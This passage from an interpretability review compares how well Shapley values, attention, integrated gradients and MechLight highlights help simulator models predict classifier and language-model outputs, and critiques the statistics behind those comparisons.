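Evidence from a different task also suggests that context matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) explained the answers that three generative models gave to questions about Wikipedia passages. A fourth model, GPT-5-mini, had to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. It received the passage, both questions and the first answer. In one condition, it also received a sentence naming the most influential part of the passage.

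The share of exactly correct predictions rose by 16.9, 9.9 and 14.7 points for the three models when the explanation was a whole sentence of the passage, and changed by −0.3, −1.1 and 0.6 points when it was a single token. Showing three tokens instead of one made only a small difference.

Unlike Sun and colleagues' comparison, this one does not equalise the amount of text, because a sentence has many more words than a token. But more words did not always help, since the gains fell to between 8.1 and 8.9 points when Hong and Roth named the most influential tokens as well as the sentence. GPT-5-mini had the full passage in every condition, so highlighting a sentence could only direct it to a useful part of that passage.

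Context does not explain the ranking of the methods, because all three produce phrases in the span-pair test and single tokens in the single-token test, where Shapley values have their clearest lead. Shapley token explanations also have a higher mean gain (4.7 points) than the span pairs from attention (4.0) or integrated gradients (4.1). This is mainly due to BART. On BERT, the span pairs from integrated gradients did better than Shapley tokens in all four settings. The overall means suggest that a well-chosen set of single words can be as useful to a simulator as a pair of phrases.

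### Highlights that guide written explanations

The best form also depends on what the highlights are for. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024), Yuan, Sun and colleagues used all three forms to help a model write explanations in ordinary sentences. Their method, G-TEx, works as follows:

1. Train a language model such as T5 to predict the label.
2. Extract single tokens, token pairs or span pairs that explain its predictions.
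3. Turn these highlights into a graph, with links between the words.
4. Add a layer to the model that passes information along the links, and train it to predict the label and write an explanation.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the written explanations were faithful by inserting a word into the input. An explanation counted as unfaithful if it omitted the inserted word even though the insertion had changed the prediction.

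According to the summary in Sun's thesis, token pairs and span pairs brought larger improvements on e-SNLI, where the model compares a premise with a hypothesis. Single tokens did best on ComVE, where the model decides which of two statements makes sense. She suggests that links between parts of the input matter less there, because the first part is always the same and the important differences lie in the two statements.

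On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, token pairs gave the lowest rate of unfaithful explanations, 21.18%, and two other kinds of graph layer came within 0.6 points of it. Span pairs produced explanations closer to the human-written ones.

The e-SNLI result agrees with the simulator results on span pairs but not on token pairs, which were the least useful form for simulators. The difference may come from how the models receive the links. In G-TEx, a link between "crowd" and "lonely" is part of the network, so information can pass directly between the two words. A simulator has to infer the link from a shared rank mark or from the comma between two words in a list. The poor results for token pairs may therefore have more to do with how the pairs were displayed than with the pairs themselves.

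G-TEx's comparison of explanation forms concerns a different use of highlights, so it does not explain why Shapley values outperform the other methods. It does suggest that the simulator results may not hold for every task.

### Direct effects on the output

Shapley values probably succeed with single tokens because they measure how words affect the output that the simulator has to predict. Attention weights don't measure a word's effect on the label, so highlights based on them may mislead the simulator.

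If this explanation were right, the method that best identifies influential words should help the simulator most. This was true for BART, where Shapley values were both the most comprehensive and the most helpful method for single tokens. For BERT, attention was the most comprehensive method but gained only 2.3 points on average, compared with 3.7 for Shapley values.

The comprehensiveness test used as many tokens as there were in the top three span pairs, while the simulatability test used only the top pair. Shapley values could be better at choosing the first few words and attention better at choosing the next few, but Sun and colleagues do not report whether this was so.

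The token-pair results are a further problem for this explanation. Bivariate Shapley also measures effects on the output, but its gains average 2.5 points, slightly below the 2.9 for attention. This might be because strong words repeat across pairs. Otherwise, it is unclear why measuring effects on the output helps with single words but not with pairs.

The direction of a word's effect may matter more than its size. A ranking by signed Shapley values puts words that support the explained label first and words that oppose it last. Integrated gradients can do the same only if each word's scores are summed over the embedding dimensions. Sun and colleagues don't specify whether they used this sum or the norm. If they used the norm, the simulator would have received a mixture of supporting and opposing words, and integrated gradients would have lost much of their expected advantage over attention.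 Running the simulator on both versions would show how much direction matters.

### Agreement with people

Shapley values' lead does not come mainly from highlighting the words that people consider important. For BART on SNLI, Shapley tokens had the lowest agreement with human annotations of the three methods, well below random tokens. Shapley values still had their largest gain there, while attention gained only 1.5 points with brackets.

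The span-pair results for BERT on SNLI are similar. Attention matched the pairs that people had marked far better than the other methods did, but it helped the simulator least in both formats, while integrated gradients helped most.

Low agreement with annotators does not prove that the gains come from information about the explained model, because words the annotators did not mark could still help a simulator with the task in general. Hong and Roth tested whether the models' written reasoning gives this kind of general help. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct predictions by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by 18.2 points on average for the other two models' answers, so much of the benefit came from information about the task.

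The same swap could be done with highlights by training a simulator to predict BART's labels from texts marked with BERT's Shapley tokens. If the simulator gained nearly as much as with BART's own highlights, we could learn little about BART from the 8.3 points.

### The number of highlighted words

The methods may also highlight different numbers of words, if each method's word limit is based on its own span pairs. If the span pairs from Shapley values were longer, the Shapley token explanations would contain more words and could help a simulator for that reason alone.

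The token-pair results count against the idea that Shapley's single tokens helped because the method highlighted more words. Token pairs have the same allowance as single tokens, so more words should have helped Shapley's pairs too, but they did no better than the other methods' pairs. Sun and colleagues could check this directly by reporting the average number of highlighted words per method.

### Weaknesses of the other two methods

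Shapley values may do best partly because the study used weak versions of the alternatives. The attention scores come from the connection to the first token, a choice that suits BERT's classifier better than BART's. Computing Shapley values doesn't require choosing a token in this way.

The gains fit this account. For single tokens, Shapley values beat attention by 1.4 points on average for BERT and by 3.5 for BART. A method that combines many attention heads, such as AT2, would better test whether attention contains the information a simulator needs.

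Integrated gradients did worst for BART on FEVER, where their gains were 0.7 and 0.3 points. Their attribution scores there were also spread more evenly than random ones. When scores are nearly equal, small errors can change which words rank highest, so the highlights in this case may have been close to arbitrary. The choice of baseline, the number of steps or the way of combining embedding dimensions could all be responsible.

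Kernel SHAP's sampling errors are unlikely to explain why Shapley values help a simulator most. These errors should make the rankings less informative, so exact Shapley values would probably help at least as much.

### Information about the label

The explanations could still encode the predicted label. This risk is greatest for methods that compute their scores for that label, because the explanation the simulator sees then depends on the answer it has to guess.

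Suppose the model's decision on the race-car pair is close, with "lonely" supporting contradiction and "man" supporting entailment. The Shapley values explain the predicted label, so "lonely" comes first if the model predicts contradiction and "man" comes first if it predicts entailment. The simulator can therefore infer the model's decision from the top word, even if neither word was important to the decision. An attention list from the same head would be the same in both cases.

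Label information in the scores could explain why Shapley values help more than attention in the single-token test. But integrated gradients also depend on the label, and their single-token gains are no higher than attention's. Shapley token pairs also produce no higher gains than attention pairs. Label information is therefore at best part of the explanation, unless some feature of the other scores hides its effect.

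A fairer test would show the simulator three lists for every input, one for each label and always in the same order. The lists would be the same whichever label the model had predicted, so the choice of which label to explain could no longer reveal the prediction. If Shapley values still led, that would be much stronger evidence that they give the simulator information about the model's reasons.

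### How reliable the ranking is

The mean gain of 2.2 points for attention and integrated gradients is hard to interpret without a simulator trained on random highlights for comparison. If training on random highlights also gave a gain of two points, these two methods would have contributed almost nothing, and only about 2.7 of the 4.7 points for Shapley values would reflect which words were highlighted.

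The gains for each model and dataset also share one control simulator. For example, all 18 gains for BART on FEVER are measured against a control score of 73.4. If another training run of the control had scored one point higher, four of these gains would have been negative. All 72 published gains are positive, but they depend on only four control runs, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. An unusually low or high control score would not change the ranking of the methods, because it would shift all their gains equally.

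Differences between training runs could change the ranking, but with only one score per simulator, nobody can tell how likely that is.

The unstated size of the simulators' test set is another limit. A fifth of the 4,000 test instances would be 800. The appendix suggests that the pool might have been smaller, at 3,865 instances for SNLI and 3,206 for FEVER, which would leave even fewer. For a simulator with an accuracy of 85%, the standard error on 800 instances is

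$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{800}} \approx 0.013$$

or about 1.3 points. This treats F1 as accuracy, which is only approximately right.

Both simulators in a comparison face the same instances, so the standard error of the difference between them depends on how often exactly one of them is correct. If this happened on 10% of the 800 instances, the standard error would be about 1.1 points, and a difference would have to exceed roughly 2.2 points to be significant at the 5% level. For single tokens, Shapley values beat attention by more than 2.2 points in three of the eight settings, all of them on BART. They beat integrated gradients by more than that in four settings, and by about 2.2 points in a fifth.

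By the same standard, integrated gradients' lead for span pairs on BERT is not significant in any setting. Its largest margin over the next method is 1.0 point. Attention's 0.1-point lead for BERT on FEVER would be less than one instance in 800.

The simulator's architecture is another source of doubt. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which studies concept-based explanations, notes that the nature of the simulator changes what the test evaluates, and reports that large language models can bypass the explanations they receive. Sun and colleagues' simulators always share the explained model's architecture, so we cannot tell whether Shapley span pairs did better on BART because they explain it better or because a BART simulator makes better use of them. The preference for lists or brackets could also come from the simulators. Training each type of simulator on both models' outputs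 would separate these effects.

When single-token results are averaged over the two formats, Shapley values lead attention by 1.2 points on SNLI and 1.5 on FEVER for BERT, and by 3.2 and 3.9 points for BART. Their leads over integrated gradients, in the same order, are 0, 3.0, 1.8 and 5.0 points. If these four combinations of model and dataset were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average lead would run from 0.4 to 4.5 points over attention and from −0.9 to 5.7 over integrated gradients. The intervals are only a rough guide, because there are just four combinations and they are not a random sample. Shapley values probably help these simulators more than last-layer attention when the highlights are single words. Their advantage over integrated gradients is less certain, and could depend on the version of integrated gradients that Sun and colleagues used.

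## The comparison on generative language models

Shapley values lead on SNLI and FEVER, but this result comes from simulators of two small classifiers. Three studies of generative language models help show whether it holds more widely, although none compares Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients with each other.

### Answers from a text and answers from memory

A generative model can answer a question from a text that the user supplies or from what it learned in training. The difference matters in fact verification, because a model that classifies a claim from what it learned in training may not be using the evidence. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2026), Sun and colleagues built questions whose answers show which source the model used. One question is where the Welsh football club Newport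 County has its headquarters. Without any text, the model answers "Newport". If it answers "Ankara" when given a made-up passage that places the club there, it took the answer from the passage.

They asked each model every question without a text first, and kept only the questions where the supplied text contradicted the model's own answer. The models then answered in four situations:

- with one text that contradicts the model's memory;
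- with one irrelevant text that contains a wrong answer, such as a passage that places a wrestling company in Santiago;
- with two texts that contradict both the model's memory and each other;
- with one irrelevant text and one that contradicts the model's memory.

The five models were GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), two sizes of Pythia (2.8 and 6.9 billion) and two sizes of Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion). Of the four datasets, World Capital and CounterFact have short texts, while those in Fakepedia and ConflictQA are on average 13 to 19 times as long.

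Sun and colleagues tested four methods, including their own, MechLight, but not Shapley values. *Single-token removal* replaces one token at a time with a padding token and measures how far the answer's logit falls. Their integrated gradients start from padding tokens and take ten steps. These settings are probably not the best for the method, since Enguehard's BERT models did better with mask tokens than with padding, and ten steps left a 12% error in the two-word example. The attention scores come from one head in the last layer, at the position where the model generates its answer.

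### How MechLight chooses a head

MechLight also displays the attention weights of a single head, but it searches every layer and chooses the head by its effect on the answer. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, and the model computes the logits of the next token from the final version of that vector. One can therefore estimate a head's direct contribution to a word's logit by multiplying what the head adds to the running vector, $\mathbf{r}_h$, by the word's output vector, $\mathbf{w}$. The method has three steps:

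1. Take the answer the model gave, $a$, and its rival, $a'$, such as "Ankara" and "Newport".
2. Compute $S_h = (\mathbf{w}_a - \mathbf{w}_{a'}) \cdot \mathbf{r}_h$ for every head, and choose the head with the highest value.
3. Use that head's attention weights, at the position where the model writes the answer, as the token scores.

Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of "Ankara" and 2.8 to that of "Newport", while another adds 1.5 to "Ankara" and subtracts 0.5 from "Newport". The first head raises the logit of "Ankara" more but hardly affects the choice between the two cities. MechLight picks the second, which raises "Ankara" relative to "Newport" by 2 instead of 0.2.

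This choice is better founded than matching heads to slices of the final vector, because it uses what each head adds. It is still only an estimate. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that later layers can cancel a head's contribution, and that a head's attention weights do not necessarily show which tokens caused the answer. The method differs from Cohen-Wang and colleagues' AT2, which combines all the heads.

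### Predicting the source from five numbers

In the comparison on SNLI and FEVER, a simulator read a marked text and predicted a label. The test of context use is much narrower. A predictor receives the five highest token scores from the supplied text and predicts whether the answer came from the text or from memory. When there are two texts, it receives five scores from each and predicts which text the model used. It never receives the words, their positions or the question. It may learn that a peak, such as a top score of 0.4 with the rest close to zero, usually means the model used the text, but it cannot determine whether the peak belongs to "Ankara" or to "the".

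The first of two measures is *normalised mutual information*, the share of the uncertainty about the source $Y$ that the scores $X$ remove:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the source without knowing the scores, which is 1 bit if text and memory are equally common. To estimate $H(Y \mid X)$, for each instance Sun and colleagues find the five instances with the most similar scores and count how many of their answers came from the text. If four out of five did, the remaining entropy is 0.72 bits, so knowing the scores removes 28% of the uncertainty.

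Five neighbours are too few for this estimate. Even if the scores were random, the neighbours would often split four to one or five to none by chance. The formula would then give a false reduction in uncertainty of about 17% when the sources are equally common, and a larger one when one source is more common.

The second measure, *description length*, avoids this problem. A small neural network trains on the first tenth of the instances, predicts the source of the next ten, learns from those and continues. Its average cost per instance is

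$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log_2 p_{t-1}(y_t \mid x_t)$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is the probability that the network, trained on the earlier instances, gives to the correct source $y_t$. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, so a lower total is better. The network has to predict each source before it learns the answer, which means that random scores cannot help it in the long run. Sun and colleagues average the result over ten random orders of the data.

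### What the scores revealed

With one conflicting text, single-token removal reduced the uncertainty about the source by about 20%, and MechLight reduced it by about 16.5%. Integrated gradients and attention each reduced it by about 9%. With two conflicting texts, MechLight reduced the uncertainty more than single-token removal did.

The table also shows how well each method located the answer in the text. The *reciprocal rank* is 1 if the answer token has the highest score, 1/2 if it has the second highest, and so on. The values for one text are medians, except for attention, and the values for two texts are averages.

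| Method | Uncertainty removed, one conflicting text | Uncertainty removed, two texts | Reciprocal rank, one conflicting text | Reciprocal rank, two texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token removal | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 | no figure |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | no figure | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Attention | about 9% | no figure | 0.147 (mean) | 0.162 |

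The percentages should be read with caution. MechLight's 16.5% is no more than random scores should produce under the published formula, and the 9% for the two weakest methods is less, so the calculation probably differed somewhat from its description. The order of the methods is more reliable, because comparing them by description length gave a similar order.

Sun and colleagues conclude that attention and integrated gradients have no value for showing how a model uses a text. Their results support this for attention, but the conclusion is too harsh on integrated gradients, which were nearly as good as MechLight at finding the answer token. Someone who sees "Ankara" highlighted gets information that the predictor lacked, because it received only the size of the scores. A simulator that read the marked text might therefore have gained more from integrated gradients.

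MechLight, however, may have an unfair advantage at revealing the source. It chooses the head that most favours the text's answer when the model's answer came from the text, and the head that most favours the remembered answer when it came from memory. If these two kinds of head distribute their attention differently, the scores will reveal the source because the method used it to choose the head, which would be a form of label encoding. The method could avoid this by always choosing the head that most favours the text's answer, whatever the model answered.

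The method also needs both possible answers in advance. Anyone who knows that the answer in the passage is "Ankara" and the answer in the model's memory is "Newport" can identify the source from the model's answer, without any highlights. MechLight's success at locating the answer token is stronger evidence for it, because the source is the same for every instance in that task.

As on SNLI and FEVER, comprehensiveness predicted the other results poorly. With one conflicting text, attention had the highest comprehensiveness for Qwen2.5-7B on both datasets with published scores, yet it was poor at revealing the source. MechLight had lower comprehensiveness than integrated gradients in seven of eight comparisons.

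### Single-token removal and Shapley values

Single-token removal is related to the Shapley value, but it measures only the effect of removing a token from the full text, which is one of the many effects that a Shapley value averages. It can therefore count an interaction twice or give redundant tokens scores of zero. For example, if a long passage mentions Ankara three times, removing one mention might not change the output. This could be one reason single-token removal did badly at finding the answer in long texts. Sun and colleagues suggest other reasons, including that a padding token makes the input unusual and that small fluctuations decide which tokens reach the top five when many have nearly equal effects.

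The good results for removal on short texts fit the idea that measuring effects on the output helps an observer. They are a reason to test Shapley values on the same questions, but we can't infer from them how Shapley values would do.

### Position and length

All four methods favoured one position when the input contained two long texts. Attention and MechLight tended to rank the first text higher even when the answer came from the second. Single-token removal and integrated gradients tended to do the opposite. The pattern remained after Sun and colleagues swapped the texts, so the texts' content does not explain it.

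The models may depend more on some positions than on others, and part of the bias would then be accurate. But the methods are biased in opposite directions on the same models and inputs, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. For a claim with two pieces of evidence, such as the one about the Rodney King riots, a highlight in the second piece could be partly due to that piece's position.

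The methods were also less accurate on longer texts. On ConflictQA, all of them struggled to rank the answer token in their top ten. Sun and colleagues examined 50 failures from each dataset in which the model had copied its answer from the text but the answer was not among the five highest-scoring tokens. In about a third of the failures on the two short datasets, the explanation highlighted punctuation or words such as "the". In about half of those on ConflictQA, it highlighted a name or description near the answer. In some failures, including about half of those on World Capital, it highlighted the question instead.

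Sun writes in her thesis that newer attribution methods designed for large language models still have these weaknesses. She also considers MechLight's reliance on one head a limitation, because a single head may not carry all the information behind an answer. This could matter more in larger models, where more heads may contribute to an answer.

### Shapley scores put into words

Hong and Roth tested Shapley values on generative models. They left out attention and integrated gradients because neither has a standard version for these models and because researchers still dispute whether attention explains anything. They asked whether Shapley scores, when put into words, help an observer as much as the model's own explanation of its reasoning.

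The comparison used 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions have no answer. An approximate Shapley method removed parts of the passage and scored each sentence by its effect on the probability of the model's answer to the first question, then scored the words within the top sentence. A template turned the result into a statement, for example that the model relies mainly on a certain sentence, and the statement quoted that sentence in full. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to the other question, with or without this statement.

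The table compares quoted sentences and tokens with the other explanations by how many percentage points each adds to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top-scoring token, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top-scoring parts, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
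| Model's justification after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The models' step-by-step reasoning helped most, but justifications they wrote after answering helped much less than a quoted sentence. Rewriting the Shapley evidence as fluent prose removed most of its benefit. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence added only 4.5 points, so the Shapley scores contributed something beyond the presence of a quotation.

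It is less clear how much the scores reveal about the model. Hong and Roth write that GPT-5-mini had the passage in both conditions, but the prompts in their appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. One of their examples also suggests that the passage was missing. Asked when an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, GPT-5-mini predicted 1890, although the model's reasoning cites a passage that mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263.

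If GPT-5-mini did not have the passage, a quoted sentence would have given it facts it lacked, not just pointed it to a useful part of the text. One of those facts might happen to answer the second question, whichever model was answering. The missing passage would also explain why the rewritten versions had so little effect, since GPT-4o-mini tended to keep only the facts that supported the first answer. It would not explain why also naming the most important token reduced the gain, so it is probably not the only cause.

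Two further checks by Hong and Roth suggest that the result for quoted sentences may be fragile. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the predictor of Llama's answers, a quoted sentence added only 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9. The second check resembled the tests of Pruthi and colleagues, in which a student model trains on explanations but does not see them at test time. A student trained on both answers and quoted sentences did no better than one trained on answers alone, with changes between −1.0 and 0.2 points, but step-by-step reasoning improved the student's predictions by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral.

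The SNLI and FEVER results favoured Shapley values most clearly for single tokens, the form that failed here. But on SNLI and FEVER, the simulator received an explanation of the prediction it had to guess, while GPT-5-mini received an explanation of a different answer. Knowing that "Arthur" was the most important word for a question about who patented an engine is little help in predicting how the model will answer another question.

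### An earlier negative result

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) had already tested attention and integrated gradients on generative models, and neither helped. It used yes-or-no questions about subjects such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and power-seeking. These questions have no objectively correct answer, so an explanation cannot raise the score just by helping the observer solve the task. That kind of help may have contributed to the gains on SNLI and FEVER.

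Each question came from a template with five blanks, each with 15 possible fillings. Some fillings appeared only in the test, so an observer had to understand what drove the model's answers rather than recall similar cases. For every test question, the observer, GPT-4, received ten similar questions, each with the model's probability of answering yes and an explanation, but no explanation for the test question itself. The attention scores came from the last layer, and the explanations from both methods listed the 25 highest-scoring tokens.

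Mills and colleagues measured the gap between the predicted and the actual probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Explained model | No explanation | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-Alpaca, 3 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The model's own written rationales did not help on average either, and neither did similar questions with a different answer.

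GPT-4 could use a good explanation when it had one. In a separate test, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula and described the formula to GPT-4. A rough description lowered the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights lowered it to 0.16. Ten people also made predictions for part of the benchmark. No explanation clearly helped them overall, although highlighted words helped them with the hiring decisions.

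The lists were probably part of the problem because they ranked tokens by absolute value, which for integrated gradients mixes words that support an answer with words that oppose it. GPT-4 also predicted better than people in nearly every condition, which left less for an explanation to add. The result applies to the models and predictor of 2023, and a stronger predictor might make better use of the same lists. The study did not test Shapley values.

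### Models with closed weights

Many people who want an explanation can only send text to a model and read its reply. The methods differ in how much access they require beyond that.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Usable with closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Outputs for many altered inputs | Yes |
| Single-token removal | One output per removed token | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients with respect to the embeddings | No |
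| Attention | Attention weights, and internal vectors to choose a head | No |
| MechLight | Attention weights, the output of every head and the output vectors of words | No |
| The model's own reasoning | A prompt that asks for it | Yes, if the provider shows it |

Shapley values and single-token removal work best when the provider also returns the probability of each answer. Without probabilities, users have to send each altered input several times and count how often the answer changes, or measure how far the new text differs from the old one. Both measures are coarser, and repeated sampling multiplies the number of runs, which is already high for Shapley values. Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens requires fewer runs, and sentence-level scores were also the form that helped GPT-5-mini.

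Closed access also limits the choice of baseline. A user who can send only text cannot replace a word with a zero vector and may not be able to insert a padding token. The user can only delete the word or replace it with another word or a visible blank, and each of these can change the meaning of the sentence.

One could compute integrated gradients or attention weights on an open model that gives the same answers. However, the scores would describe the open model and might not apply to the original, because two models can reach the same label by relying on different words.
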